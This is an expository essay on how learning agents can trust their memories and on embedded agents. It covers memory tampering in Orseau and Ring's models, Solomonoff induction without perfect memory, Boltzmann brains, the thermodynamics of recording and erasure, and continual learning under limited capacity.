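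A biased coin does better than a fair one here. Suppose the agent goes left 99% of the time when its memory is blank, and always goes right when its memory is "won". It will almost certainly go left at step 2. About 100 steps later it goes right by chance and wins, and from then on it goes right every time. In the 1% of cases where it goes right at step 2, it still wins about every other step, so its expected average across both cases is 99.5%. A smaller chance of going right brings this closer to 100%, but at zero the agent is deterministic again and earns nothing. Similarly, a smaller probability δ of leaving an end state was better for the two-coin machine, as long as it wasn't zero.

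The deterministic agent fails because it can't tell step 2 from step 3. A watch would serve it as well as a coin does. With a watch, it could go left at step 2 and right at every later step, and so win every time from step 3 on.

Orseau and Ring compare their theorem to game theory, where a player must sometimes choose moves at random to avoid being predictable. They suggest that random policies may be necessary in some universes, perhaps including ours. As with the two-coin machine, the random numbers must come from outside the agent's memory, and here the environment must also have no control over their source.

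### The probability of a memory state

So far the agent has trusted its memory. An agent that knows the environment can rewrite its memory has to treat that memory as evidence and ask which environments would be likely to produce it. It has only its present memory state m and no clock, so it doesn't know how many steps have passed.

Orseau and Ring first consider an agent that only observes. They define the probability of m as

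P(m) = Σ w(q) × F(q, m), where the sum runs over all environments q and w(q) is the prior weight of q.

F(q, m) is a weighted share of the time that q keeps the memory in state m:

F(q, m) = (1/Γ) × Σ γ(t), where the sum runs over the steps t at which q produces m.

Here γ(t) is the weight of step t, and Γ is the sum of the weights of all steps. The evidence that m provides for one environment over another is the ratio of their values of F. The two-coin problem used the same kind of ratio, but the machine there kept returning to the same few states. A growing memory may pass through each state only once in an endless series of steps, and the unweighted fraction of time it spends in each state is then zero.

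The weights γ(t) solve this problem but introduce an arbitrary choice. Some steps have to count for more than others, because infinitely many equal weights have no finite sum. Suppose environment A always produces m and environment B produces it at every third step. If the weight halves at each step, F is 1 for A and 1/7 for B, so m favours A by 7 to 1. If the weights shrink very slowly, m favours A by only about 3 to 1. The agent can't determine from its observations which weights are right.

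According to Orseau and Ring, the closest one can get to equal weights is γ(t) = 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that prints t. Oddly, this gives step 1,000,000 more weight than most other seven-digit steps, because a shorter program can print a round number.

For an agent that also acts, the calculation runs into an infinite regress. To choose its best action now, the agent has to work out what it would do at the next step. But by then it will no longer know its present memory state, so it will have to consider every state that could have led to the new one and what it would have done in each. Those choices depend on the same reasoning it is trying to carry out now. AIXI avoids the problem because it knows its past for certain and only has to reason about the future.

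Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They then multiply the weight of each step by the fraction of those sequences that make q produce m at that step. This gives a definite answer, but the agent has to ignore what it knows about its own policy, which is what let it detect forgeries. For example, if the environment simply copies the agent's actions into its memory and the agent always chooses 1, the memory after 20 steps is certain to be twenty 1s. The formula gives that memory a probability of about one in a million, since only one of the 2²⁰ possible action sequences produces it.

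### Inferring the past from the present

*Solomonoff induction without perfect memory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, approaches the same problem by changing the Solomonoff predictor's input. The standard predictor predicts the future from the past. An agent without perfect memory has to estimate the past from its present memory, and that estimate depends on how the world works, which the predictor was supposed to work out. The post concludes that the agent must infer both past and future from the present.

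The post represents the agent's entire present state as a whole number n. The hypotheses are programs that each print an endless sequence of whole numbers. In a sequence that contains n, the numbers before it are the agent's past states and the numbers after it are its future ones. Shorter programs get more weight, as usual. The post also lowers the weight of a hypothesis if n appears late in its sequence, to suppress two absurd explanations of the agent's memories.

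The "timeless" hypothesis is a program that computes the true history without printing it, stops at the present step, and then prints n over and over. It implies that the agent has always had exactly its present memories and always will. The program is slightly longer than the true one because it must specify when to stop, but n appears at the start of its sequence.

The "Boltzmann brain" hypothesis is named after a puzzle in cosmology. Given enough time, random fluctuations of matter should sometimes assemble a brain with detailed memories of a past that never happened. The post's counterpart is a program that prints 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The program is extremely short and eventually reaches any n, but it implies that the agent's memories have no connection with anything that came before.

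A harsh penalty for late appearance favours the timeless hypothesis, and a mild one favours the Boltzmann brain. The post divides each weight by the logarithm of the age (the step at which n appears), so that both end up about equally far below the true hypothesis.

Suppose the true history has lasted 1,000 steps, and the agent has stored one new bit at each step. Its state is then a number of about 1,000 bits, which the counting program reaches only at around step 2^1000:

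| Hypothesis | Age of the present state | Age penalty | Effect of program length | Weight relative to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True history | 1,000 | Divide by 10 | None | 1 |
| Timeless | 0 | None | 10 bits longer: divide by 1,000 | 1/100 |
| Boltzmann brain | About 2^1000 | Divide by 1,000 | s bits shorter: multiply by 2^s | 2^s/100 |

The factor 2^s is a serious weakness. If the true laws take just seven more bits to write down than the counting program, the Boltzmann brain still outweighs them at step 1,000. The factor stays fixed while the penalty grows, so the true laws eventually outweigh the Boltzmann brain, but with s = 20 this takes about 26 million steps.

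A steeper penalty works better in this example. Dividing by the square root of the age leaves the true history about 32 times as likely as the timeless one, and more likely than the counting program even if the true laws are 490 bits longer. Dividing by the age itself would be too steep, because the timeless hypothesis would then be as likely as the true history.

Both absurd explanations also occur in Orseau and Ring's formula. Orseau and Ring consider a memory of L ones, which could come from an environment that adds a 1 at every step or from one that has always presented the same L ones. With the weights 2^(−K(t)), the two explanations are about equally likely, so the agent cannot tell whether its memory is about to grow. If the weights instead halve at every step, the frozen memory is astronomically more likely when L is 100. They also describe an environment that runs through all possible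 memory states, like the counting program. Their weights make this explanation very unlikely for a long memory, because the environment takes so long to reach that state. In their framework, the timeless explanation is therefore harder to rule out than the counting one.

According to the LessWrong post, its method should be able to recover the rules of some cellular automata from a single late state, though the post doesn't include a proof that it works for any of them. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. Changes spread through the grid at a fixed speed, so the number of bits in its state can grow steadily with time, as the penalty requires.

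### Compressed and limited memories

A comment on the post objects that an agent does not have to store its observations one by one. It could store the shortest program that reproduces them, or an approximate summary if that program is too long. The size of its memory would then depend on how regular its world is, whereas the post assumes that memory grows as the agent ages.

For example, an agent that has watched the block 1 1 0 repeat for 1,000 steps could store the block in three bits and the number of steps in ten. Its state is then a 13-bit number, which the counting program reaches within 8,192 steps. The logarithmic penalty divides the Boltzmann brain's weight by at most 13 and the true history's by 10, so it favors the true history by a factor of at most 1.3 instead of 100. Dividing by the square root of the age instead raises this factor to about 3. The better the agent understands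 its world, the more it can compress its memories, and the less the penalty counts against the hypothesis that they are accidental.

A memory of fixed size causes a similar problem even without compression. A 20-bit memory has only about a million possible states, and the counting program reaches all of them in about as many steps. A logarithmic penalty can then penalize that program by a factor of at most 20. If the true laws are five bits longer than the counting program, the agent will never favor them, however long it lives. Even with the 50 terabytes that Zheng and Meister estimate for the brain's synapses, the penalty could overcome a length difference of only about 48 bits. It was designed for a memory that keeps growing, which no finite agent has.

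The post also speculates about an agent that applies the method from scratch at every step and keeps no separate record. It computes the probabilities of its next state from its present one, then moves to that state. Ordinary Solomonoff induction gradually learns fixed laws, but the laws of this agent's world could change little by little without the agent ever noticing, because all its evidence about the old laws is in its present state, which the new laws have shaped.

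*Law without law* (2017) goes further and does not assume an external world. It starts from the state of an observer and postulates that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what the observer will experience. It then derives that observers will, in the long run, seem to live in a world with simple, computable laws of probability. The paper presents this as a way to dissolve the Boltzmann brain puzzle. But because it postulates that induction from one's present state works, it gives no independent reason to trust it.

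### Grounds for trusting a memory

Accidental damage to a memory is much easier to detect than forgery, because a forger can alter the rest of the record to fit. Someone who remembers putting a key in a drawer can check by opening the drawer. If the key is there, the memory is very unlikely to be a random error. A moment later, though, the result of the check is also only a memory, and an environment that can rewrite the first memory can rewrite the second to match.

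To detect that the environment has rewritten its memory, the agent needs to compare that memory with something the environment cannot change at the same time. In Orseau and Ring's model, this is the agent's policy, along with its watch if it has one. If the environment could also change the policy, the agent could not use it to check its memory of past actions, because it might have followed a different policy when it acted. A diary helps as long as nothing edits it to match the false memory.

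Where no such comparison is possible, the agent has to rely on its prior. Suppose one program runs a world and leaves the agent's record alone, while another, 20 bits longer, runs a similar world and tampers with the record. The Solomonoff prior favours the first program by about a million to one. If both programs produce the agent's present memory, then, leaving aside any discount for time, that memory is no evidence for one over the other, and the odds stay the same whether it covers a day or a century. An agent that initially thought tampering likely would have equally little reason to change its mind.

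Such a prior is more reasonable in a world where altering records convincingly is physically harder than leaving them alone.

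## Physical memory and the direction of time

Footprints, fossils and photographs record only the past, although the basic laws of physics hardly distinguish the two directions of time. In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) explains that a video played backwards still shows events that the laws allow, if one also swaps left with right and matter with antimatter.

Dropped cups shatter, and the fragments never jump back together into a cup. Under the second law of thermodynamics, which describes this one-way behaviour, the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, apart from rare chance fluctuations. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside, and far more arrangements look like a heap of fragments than like a cup. A learner needs its states to come in some order, but whether it also needs a world with this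 one-way behaviour depends on how physical memories work.

### A record needs a known starting state

The smallest possible record is one bit. Let w be a bit in the world and m a bit of memory, and suppose an interaction flips m if w is 1 and leaves m alone if w is 0. If m starts at 0, it ends up equal to w, so the interaction copies w. If m is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, its final value carries no information about w. If m has an 89% chance of starting at 0, it has an 89% chance of ending up equal to w. When w is equally likely to be 0 or 1, m then holds half a bit of information about w, as much as the noisy answers that are wrong 11% of the time.

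This interaction has no direction in time, since repeating it restores m to its old value. It could even produce a record of the future. Suppose the interaction will take place tomorrow, and someone knows for certain that m will be 0 afterwards. Then m must equal w beforehand, so anyone who reads m today learns tomorrow's value of w. We have no such memories because we never know the final state of a memory in advance, whereas we do know initial states, such as that a film was blank before its exposure.

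A flash drive that its owner will wipe tomorrow night will end up blank whatever it contains now, so no one could work out its present contents from its future state. Wiping turns many possible states into one, and this gives memory its direction in time. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state, so the information that distinguished the drive's old states must pass into its surroundings.

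A reusable memory therefore goes through a cycle:

1. A wipe leaves it blank, whatever it held before.
2. An interaction copies something from the world into it.
3. It stays stable until something reads it.
4. Another wipe makes it ready for use again.

### What wiping costs

The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum cost of wiping in 1961. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has two possible states before the wipe and one afterwards. Its entropy falls by one bit, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. If their temperature is T, they receive heat of at least

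k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. At that limit, erasing 50 terabytes, the upper estimate for the brain's synapses, would take about a millionth of a joule. The brain uses about 20 joules every second, so Landauer's limit does not keep its memory small.

Landauer's limit applies only to wiping. Copying a bit onto a blank memory requires no minimum energy. Neither does clearing a bit when another copy survives and the device uses it, because repeating the copying interaction returns the memory to 0. The minimum average energy needed to wipe a bit that is 1 in 90% of cases is 0.47 times that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1. Landauer's principle doesn't limit how much anyone can learn from a stored bit, or how many samples a learner needs.

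A finite learner that keeps learning has to erase information, even if it has no separate step for doing so. In the plain counter that tells two coins apart, heads leads to the top state from both the top state and the one below, and afterwards the machine has no record of which one it came from. After a billion tosses, a ten-state counter has received nearly a billion bits but holds at most 3.3 bits. Unless something else has kept the rest, they have gone into the surroundings as heat.

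Erasing a memory slowly enough moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings without creating any. But erasing still requires energy in the form of work, which could come from a battery or from heat flowing from a hot place to a cold one. A world in equilibrium can't supply this work, because its temperature is the same everywhere and it has no charged batteries or similar sources.

A learner could bring its own supply of order in the form of blank memory. Ebtekar measures the entropy of a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and treats compressible strings as a resource. A very short program prints a thousand 0s, while a typical string of a thousand bits needs a program about a thousand bits long. A blank memory of a thousand bits can therefore take up at most about a thousand bits of disorder from elsewhere before it is full.

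A blank memory could still last a long time. A learner that took in ten bits per second would need more than a million years to fill 50 terabytes, if nothing damaged the memory in the meantime. The learner could learn in a world with no other source of order, and its memory would have its own direction in time, from blank to full.

### Which memories need the second law

Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, develop a classification of memory systems that Wolpert first proposed in 1992. They call any physical system a memory if its present state gives information about the outside world at some other time, past or future. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* calls their two main kinds of memory "computer-type" and "photograph-type".

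A computer-type memory is useful only to someone who also knows something about the present state of its surroundings. Someone who reads one part of a computer's working memory and knows which program is running can calculate what other parts held a moment ago and what they will hold a moment later. Such a memory works in both directions of time and does not need the second law, but using it requires detailed knowledge of whatever affects the outcome. Wolpert and Kipper note that large computer systems meet this condition only because engineers build in a huge amount of error correction.

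Weather forecasts combine measurements of the present with a model of how the atmosphere changes. *Modeling the Arrows of Time* points out that they become unreliable after about a week. By contrast, a written note of today's weather takes almost no effort or expertise and can last for millennia.

The note is a photograph-type memory, which can be read without knowing the present state of the atmosphere. Wolpert and Kipper explain how this works with a beach that is smooth except for one line of footprints:

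- A beach that looks like this was almost certainly in a state that the last high tide could smooth, without, say, a hole tens of metres deep.
- The waves turn any such beach into the same smooth one.
- Starting from a smooth beach, the present pattern depends closely on who walked there.

Wolpert and Kipper prove that when conditions of this kind hold, the memory's present state alone gives information about the past. The second condition relies on the second law of thermodynamics, because the waves make the pattern on the beach more predictable only by increasing the total entropy of the beach and water. They know of no process that could do the same for the future, but they have not proved that none exists.

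The blank state can be disordered, as long as the reader knows what kind of state it was. If stones on the floor of a cave spell "Help!", we infer that a person moved them, because stones that fall from a roof normally lie scattered at random. Here the blank state is more disordered than the record.

This example also shows where Wolpert and Kipper disagree with the philosophers David Albert and Barry Loewer, who explain records by the low entropy of the early universe. Albert's example is that a half-melted block of ice in a warm room was probably less melted a few minutes ago. Wolpert and Kipper object that such reasoning works only for things whose entropy is rising. The entropy of the weather stays about the same, because the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off waste heat, yet we know far more about the weather five weeks ago than five weeks from now. In their account, only the process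 that resets the memory has to increase entropy.

They argue that human memory is photograph-type because it is detailed and concerns only the past. Researchers still know little about how the brain physically stores information, so this conclusion relies on photograph-type memory being the only known candidate.

In *Memory and Entropy* (2022), Carlo Rovelli finds that three conditions are enough for traces to form without anyone designing them: separate systems, a difference in temperature between them, and a slow return to equilibrium. When a meteorite hits the Moon, for example, much of its energy spreads through the rock as heat, and the crater keeps its shape for a very long time. In Rovelli's account, such processes turn the low entropy of the past into information available later.

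Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that even a perfectly reversible memory, which gives off no heat, would record in the direction in which entropy increases. Their argument relies on the principle that a memory should not need fine-tuning to match the particular state it records. The bit that reveals tomorrow's value of w would need such fine-tuning, because someone would have to set it today to match an event that has not yet happened.

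### Learning machines in a world that runs down

In *The Physics of Now* (2005), the physicist James Hartle described a robot that gathers and uses information. It takes pictures of its surroundings at regular intervals and stores the newest in the first of a row of registers. To make room, it erases the oldest picture and moves the rest along one place. One process uses all the stored pictures to update a simplified model of the world, and another uses the newest picture and the model to decide what to do.

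Hartle treats past and present as features of how the robot handles information, not as divisions in spacetime itself. The laws of physics would allow a robot that acts only on an old picture, though it would always react too late. The standard robot combines a window of recent observations with a running summary. It has to erase a picture whenever it takes a new one, so it needs a continuing supply of work.

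Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023), in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, outline a learning machine that runs on a difference in temperature. It has actuators that act on the world, sensors, and an internal part that predicts what each action will make it sense. If the prediction is wrong, the machine changes its internal settings and tries again. It wastes less energy when its predictions are better, so the flow of heat drives it towards an accurate model. Because the design assumes the temperature difference, it illustrates how a gradient can power learning but doesn't prove that every learner needs one.

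Shrapnel and colleagues conclude that the machine in the same model needs no clock other than its actuator. The machine has to match each sensation with the action that led to it, and this matching also puts its sensations in order. It would do just as well if it acted at random times. But if its world drifted while it waited, the machine would have trouble telling a short wait from a long one and would have to treat the drift as noise.

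Their model is a response to Ismael, who asks in *The Open Universe* why the future seems open to an agent inside the world. Part of her answer is that low entropy in the past leaves the present with many traces of earlier events but few comparable signs of later ones. The other part is self-reference, because an agent's predictions are themselves events in the world and can change what happens. For example, a computer cannot truthfully answer whether the next word on its screen will be "no", although any other computer could. Putnam's construction uses a similar method to defeat any computable predictor.

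Self-reference has no direction in time, but an agent's decisions leave traces in the direction of increasing entropy. An agent that predicts it will turn left tomorrow can therefore still turn right, but no decision it makes now can falsify an accurate record of yesterday's turn. Ismael therefore thinks the future's openness is more than ignorance, because no amount of further information would make the prediction stable.

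Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, doubt that this explains the whole difference. A low-entropy past gives us more records of the past than signs of the future, which is a difference of degree, whereas past and future seem to differ in kind. People also predict their own decisions quite well. In their example, Pippa is considering a job in Hong Kong when she realises that she will almost certainly stay in Michigan. She then goes back to deliberating and does decide to stay.

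They suggest that one process in Pippa predicts what another will decide, without influencing the decision. If so, an agent can learn about its own behaviour from experience, as it would learn about anyone else's, as long as its predictions do not affect what it decides.

### Records that arose by chance

A photograph is evidence of the past only if the film was blank and was then exposed to the light. Reasoning that treats both directions of time alike casts doubt on whether this happened. For example, suppose 100 coins lie on a table, and for a very long time someone has been picking one at random at every step and turning it over. An observer counts 20 heads. The next step has an 80% chance of bringing the count to 21, because 80 of the coins show tails. But this process looks the same in reverse, so there is also an 80% chance that the count was 21 one step earlier. The count most likely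 fell to 20 by chance and is about to rise again.

Information about an earlier time can change this conclusion:

| What else the observer knows | Chance that there were fewer heads one step earlier |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| All the coins showed tails 26 steps ago | 79% |
| All the coins showed tails 1,000 steps ago | 20% |

After 1,000 steps, the coins retain almost no trace of how they started, so knowing the start no longer helps.

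Like the table with 20 heads, the universe today has entropy far below the maximum. If that is all we know, its entropy was probably higher in the past as well. Our photographs, books and memories would then most likely be false records produced by a random fluctuation, which is the physical version of the Boltzmann brain. According to *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability* (2020), Boltzmann himself seems to have eventually favoured a fluctuation as the explanation for the order we see.

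Albert replies by adding the assumption that the very early universe had very low entropy, which he calls the "Past Hypothesis" (second row of the table). Trusting a record seems to require knowing that the recording device was blank beforehand, which would take another record, and so on without end. Albert and Loewer end this regress with the early universe, which acts as the "ultimate ready state". Albert says that its low entropy makes blank starting states likely and that the human mind takes this for granted without working it out, which is how people could trust footprints long before anyone thought about the early universe. Wolpert and Kipper think natural selection probably built in such assumptions.

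But the evidence that the universe began with low entropy also consists of present records, such as data from telescopes. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) examine this circularity in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*. The argument that we are a fluctuation starts from the laws of physics, which we know only from records of experiments. If those records are reliable, we did not arise from a fluctuation at the present moment, and if they are unreliable, we have no reason to believe the laws. *Observations of wavefunction collapse and the retrospective application of the Born rule* (2020) credits the physicist Sean Carroll with suggesting that one might dismiss Boltzmann brains for being "cognitively unstable" in this way.

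Wolpert and colleagues do not think this objection rules out the hypothesis, which can be true even if an argument for it undermines itself. They also construct a version that avoids the objection, in which the fluctuation reached its lowest entropy in the year 1000. Every experiment since then would have happened as recorded, so we would still have good evidence for the laws of physics. But all apparent traces of earlier times, such as fossils and Roman ruins, would have arisen by chance.

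The Past Hypothesis has the same mathematical form as these alternatives. Each fixes the entropy of the universe at a single moment, such as the beginning, the year 1000 or the present. Wolpert and colleagues argue that a consistent reasoner should use all the data it considers reliable, including at least the entropy at the beginning and now. Using both can rule out the ordinary Boltzmann brain. *Boltzmann Bridges* (Scharnhorst, Wolpert and Rovelli, 2024) had shown that it can also imply that entropy was slightly higher just before the present than it is now. Wolpert and Kipper expect this effect to be tiny for something as large as the universe, but nobody has calculated it.

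Wolpert and colleagues claim that before evidence for the Big Bang was discovered, scientists should arguably have concluded that they were Boltzmann brains. But under Wolpert and colleagues' own rule, those scientists should also have used any reliable note that a candle was longer yesterday. A few such notes would have shown that entropy was lower in the past, though they would only have moved the suspected fluctuation further back.

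Wolpert and colleagues do not choose between the hypotheses. They conclude that data alone cannot show that records are reliable, so a reasoner's trust in them has to come from its prior. The same is true of an agent that suspects its environment of faking its memory. A learner whose prior gave its records no weight would be no better off than the agent without memory.

### Could an unchanging structure learn?

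One could object that induction is a relation between evidence and expectations, and that relations do not need time. The Solomonoff predictor is a mathematical function, which never changes. A printed table could even contain a small part of it, listing all 256 strings of eight binary symbols with the most likely next symbol for each. The entry for 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 would be 0.

The table contains a prior and everything that follows from it for strings of that length. But it gives no particular prediction until something selects a row, and selecting the right row requires information about what has actually happened. A person who looks up the string they have observed learns something, while the table stays the same.

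Contact between a learner and the thing it learns about seems to require more than a correlation built into their structure. The pattern in each half of a crystal gives the same large amount of information about the other half, without any process taking place. If this counted as learning, every regular object would be learning about itself, and the word "learning" would no longer distinguish a learner from the thing it learns about.

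A stronger version of the objection starts from relativity, which presents the universe as a single four-dimensional whole. As Ismael describes it, this whole contains every learner that ever exists and does not change. This is correct, but learning is still a process, because the learner's states follow one another along the time dimension according to its update rule.

A printed log of the learner's states would record the learning but would not itself be a learner. A change to the learner's eleventh state could change its twelfth, whereas altering the eleventh entry in the log would leave the twelfth as it was.

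Wolpert and colleagues point out that data from a single moment are compatible with any law, because laws relate what happens at different times. A structure confined to one moment, however detailed, therefore supports conclusions about how the world behaves only if some of its parts are records of other times.

A learner therefore needs a series of states that depend on one another. The copying interaction suggests that it also needs a known state at one end of the series. If m is blank at one end, its later values carry information about w, but they carry none if its state is unknown at both ends. The basic laws do not determine which end is blank, but the learner would call the blank end the past. One blank memory at the start is enough for a learner that never wipes anything. A finite learner needs new blank states for as long as it keeps learning, so it can live only in a part of the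 world where entropy is still increasing.

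## An agent computed by a world larger than itself

The agent whose memory the environment can rewrite still has a policy that nothing can change, and something outside the world carries out that policy. Neither is true of a brain or a computer. In their paper on space-time embedded intelligence, Orseau and Ring remove both assumptions in two steps, each of which deletes something from the equations.

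### Moving the agent into the environment

The analysis starts with an agent that has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a fixed number of bits for its program and memory. Each turn, the program reads the latest observation and outputs an action and the program to use next. A utility function scores each history, and a distribution ρ gives the probability of whatever the environment does next. The best agent has the highest expected score.

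The first step, space embedding, puts the program and memory inside the environment. The agent can only propose its next program, and the environment determines which one it gets. Separate actions and observations are unnecessary because the environment can read the agent's memory directly and write anything into it. A machine outside the world still runs the program, however long that takes.

With the second step, space-time embedding, the environment runs the program too. The time limit per turn drops out, because the workings of the world determine how much computing the agent gets done. What remains is

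V(π₁ ... πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ ... πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ ... πₜ) + V(π₁ ... πₜ)], where the sum runs over the possible πₜ.

Here πₜ is everything the agent consists of at step t, u is the utility function and γₜ is the weight of that step. In the minimal model of a learner, the update rule f belonged to the agent. This formula contains only the world's rule, ρ, and the agent's own rule is a pattern that lasts as long as the world preserves it.

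The initial program π₁ must still be limited to l bits, because otherwise the best one might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the amount of code that programmers are prepared to write. After the first step, the agent can become any size the world allows.

### A heart made of cells

Their example of such an agent uses the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is live or dead and its next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside the square and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect gliders and learn to avoid them.

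Suppose the square is 100 cells wide, with the heart in the middle. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so it takes about 200 steps to get from a corner to the heart. No influence travels faster than one cell per step, so information about the glider takes at least 50 steps to reach the heart. That leaves at most about 150 steps for a response from there. This time limit follows from the rules of the grid.

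Nothing in the grid marks where the agent ends. Its central part may move out of the original square, and πₜ is then just the part of the world that the utility function takes into account. Orseau and Ring leave open what makes something the same agent over time.

Embedding also means that every reward-seeking agent does worse than some other agent in at least one world. For any program, there is a world that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1. A world that receives only an agent's actions could not do this, because it would have to give the same reward to two programs that behave the same way.

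The definition ranks initial programs without explaining how any of them learns. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, objects that someone must first supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the world. Orseau and Ring concede that we know far too little about ρ to solve their equation.

### An automaton in a universal world

According to the "big world hypothesis", the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent cannot learn the best fixed behaviour and should keep adapting. Researchers usually study this by capping an agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues derive the cap from the agent's place inside the world.

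The world that computes the agent is universal, meaning it can run any program, and local, meaning the next state of each cell depends only on a few nearby cells, by the same rule everywhere. The Game of Life has both properties. The agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

Anything within k cells of the agent can affect it over k steps. Suppose one update of the agent takes k steps, and during this time only its input cells can affect its internal cells. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is then equivalent to an ordinary agent with observations, actions and an update rule, in an environment whose full state it cannot see. So the clean input channel of the idealised theories can exist inside a world, but only if something, such as the "protective skulls" that Orseau and Ring mention, keeps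 other influences out.

The automaton's capacity is at most the number of states its internal cells can take. Twenty cells with two values each have about a million states, so without input the automaton cannot produce a pattern with a period longer than about a million steps. With input it can, because a machine that copies its input repeats only if the world does. Every embedded agent has such a limit, however large it is, because it occupies finitely many cells of an unlimited grid.

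Lewandowski and colleagues add two limits. An automaton has a minimum size, so it cannot read or write the finest details of its world. The world may also take many steps for each step the automaton takes, in which case the automaton misses what happens in between.

### Rewarding an agent for continuing to learn

They then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

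K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's next T inputs and outputs. K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that prints them when given the earlier inputs and outputs. An agent scores almost nothing if it always outputs 0, because its future is simple, or if it outputs coin tosses, because its past does not help describe its future. A high score requires a complicated future that the past makes predictable. The highest possible score grows with capacity and, apart from constants, lies between a fixed fraction of the capacity and the capacity itself.

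Lewandowski and colleagues propose, as a speculative "thesis", that interactivity measures the capability for continual adaptation. A simple machine casts doubt on this. It is a ring of 1,000 cells, filled by coin tosses, that rotates forever and outputs one cell per step. Describing its next 1,000 outputs without using its past outputs takes about 1,000 bits, but once it has made a full turn, a short instruction to repeat those outputs is enough. The ring's interactivity is therefore close to the maximum for its size, although it never learns anything. Their theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning doesn't exclude the ring, because for automata the proof equates learning with changing state.

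The version they used in experiments does exclude it. No program can compute K in general, so they replaced it with prediction error. One network, the policy, chooses actions, and a linear predictor estimates a weighted sum of the actions to come. There is no outside world, and the agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. Each step works like this:

1. The policy plans ten actions ahead.
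2. A frozen copy of the predictor and a copy that keeps learning both try to predict them.
3. A training step changes the policy to increase the frozen copy's error minus the learning copy's error.
4. The agent takes one action, and the real predictor learns from it.

The policy therefore does well if its actions are new to the predictor but easy to learn. The rotating ring would score zero once the predictor had learned the loop.

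Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks, whose layers only form weighted sums, with ReLU networks, which also set negative values to zero between layers. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing waves whose shape kept changing. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. Making the linear networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot.

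This is weak evidence about agents in general. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten planned actions makes them equivalent to 40-layer networks, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the ReLU networks' failure. The score is also zero by definition once the predictor stops learning, so the experiment can't show that an agent with some other goal, such as keeping its heart intact, has to keep learning.

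### A fixed world that seems to change

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion without building it into the goal. Their agent tries to maximize its average reward over an endless life with limited computing per step, which in practice limits how much information its state can hold. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the correct answer, a state that holds C bits can improve the average prediction by at most C bits.

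One of their examples is a bit that flips with a fixed but unknown probability p at each step. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. An agent with plenty of memory learns p and then predicts correctly 90% or 70% of the time, which averages 80%. An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest value and predict that it will stay the same, since the average flip probability is 40%. It is right 90% of the time if p is 10% and 30% of the time if p is 70%, which averages 60%. It never learns p, however long it runs, and its memory keeps changing.

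Kumar and colleagues call this the best rule for one bit, but with these numbers a randomized rule does slightly better. If the agent keeps predicting the same value until it is wrong, and then switches with probability 1/2, it is right 83% of the time in one case and 42% in the other, an average of 62.5%. As in the two-coin problem, randomness makes up for a little of the missing memory, but most of the gap to 80% remains.

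An agent that follows a flipping bit is tracking, much as *E. coli* does. In a larger world, an agent may also have to relearn facts that haven't changed. In a city of 10,000 streets that never change, a courier who can remember them all eventually has nothing left to learn. A courier who can remember only 100 has to learn new streets whenever the work moves to another district, and may later have to learn the old ones again. For this second courier, forgetting a street has the same effect as having it rebuilt. In Leung's terms, the city is a small world for the first courier and a big world for the second.

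Kumar and colleagues conclude that whether a world is changing depends on what the agent is trying to learn about. They cite an estimate that specifying the entire universe takes at most 10¹²⁰ bits. If the agent is trying to learn about all of those bits, the world isn't changing. An agent that retained everything it observed about them would eventually predict as well as if it had known them from the start, and its average shortfall after T steps would be at most 10¹²⁰/T. But an agent that had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would still have taken fewer than 10²⁷ steps, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

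### Whether a small agent has to forget

Much forgetting is a design defect that better engineering would remove. Training a neural network on a new task can wipe out its skill at an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kumar and colleagues point out that large networks use only a fraction of their physical capacity to retain information from data, so a better design might retain more with the same capacity.

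Their analysis also shows that no design can avoid error from missing information. They split this error into forgetting, the loss of useful information the agent once had, and implasticity, the failure to take in useful information when it arrives. Neither adds to the error if later observations supply the same information again.

Suppose an agent with one bit of memory sees the results of two fair coin tosses in turn, and must later report one of them, chosen at random. If it keeps the first result, it loses half a bit on average through implasticity. If it replaces the first with the second, it loses half a bit on average through forgetting. No other use of its memory loses less. But if someone will show it the first result again before asking, it loses nothing by replacing it.

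An agent whose memory is full must therefore either forget something or learn nothing new. The better choice depends on which information will be more useful. The courier does better to forget the old district, as long as the work stays in the new one.

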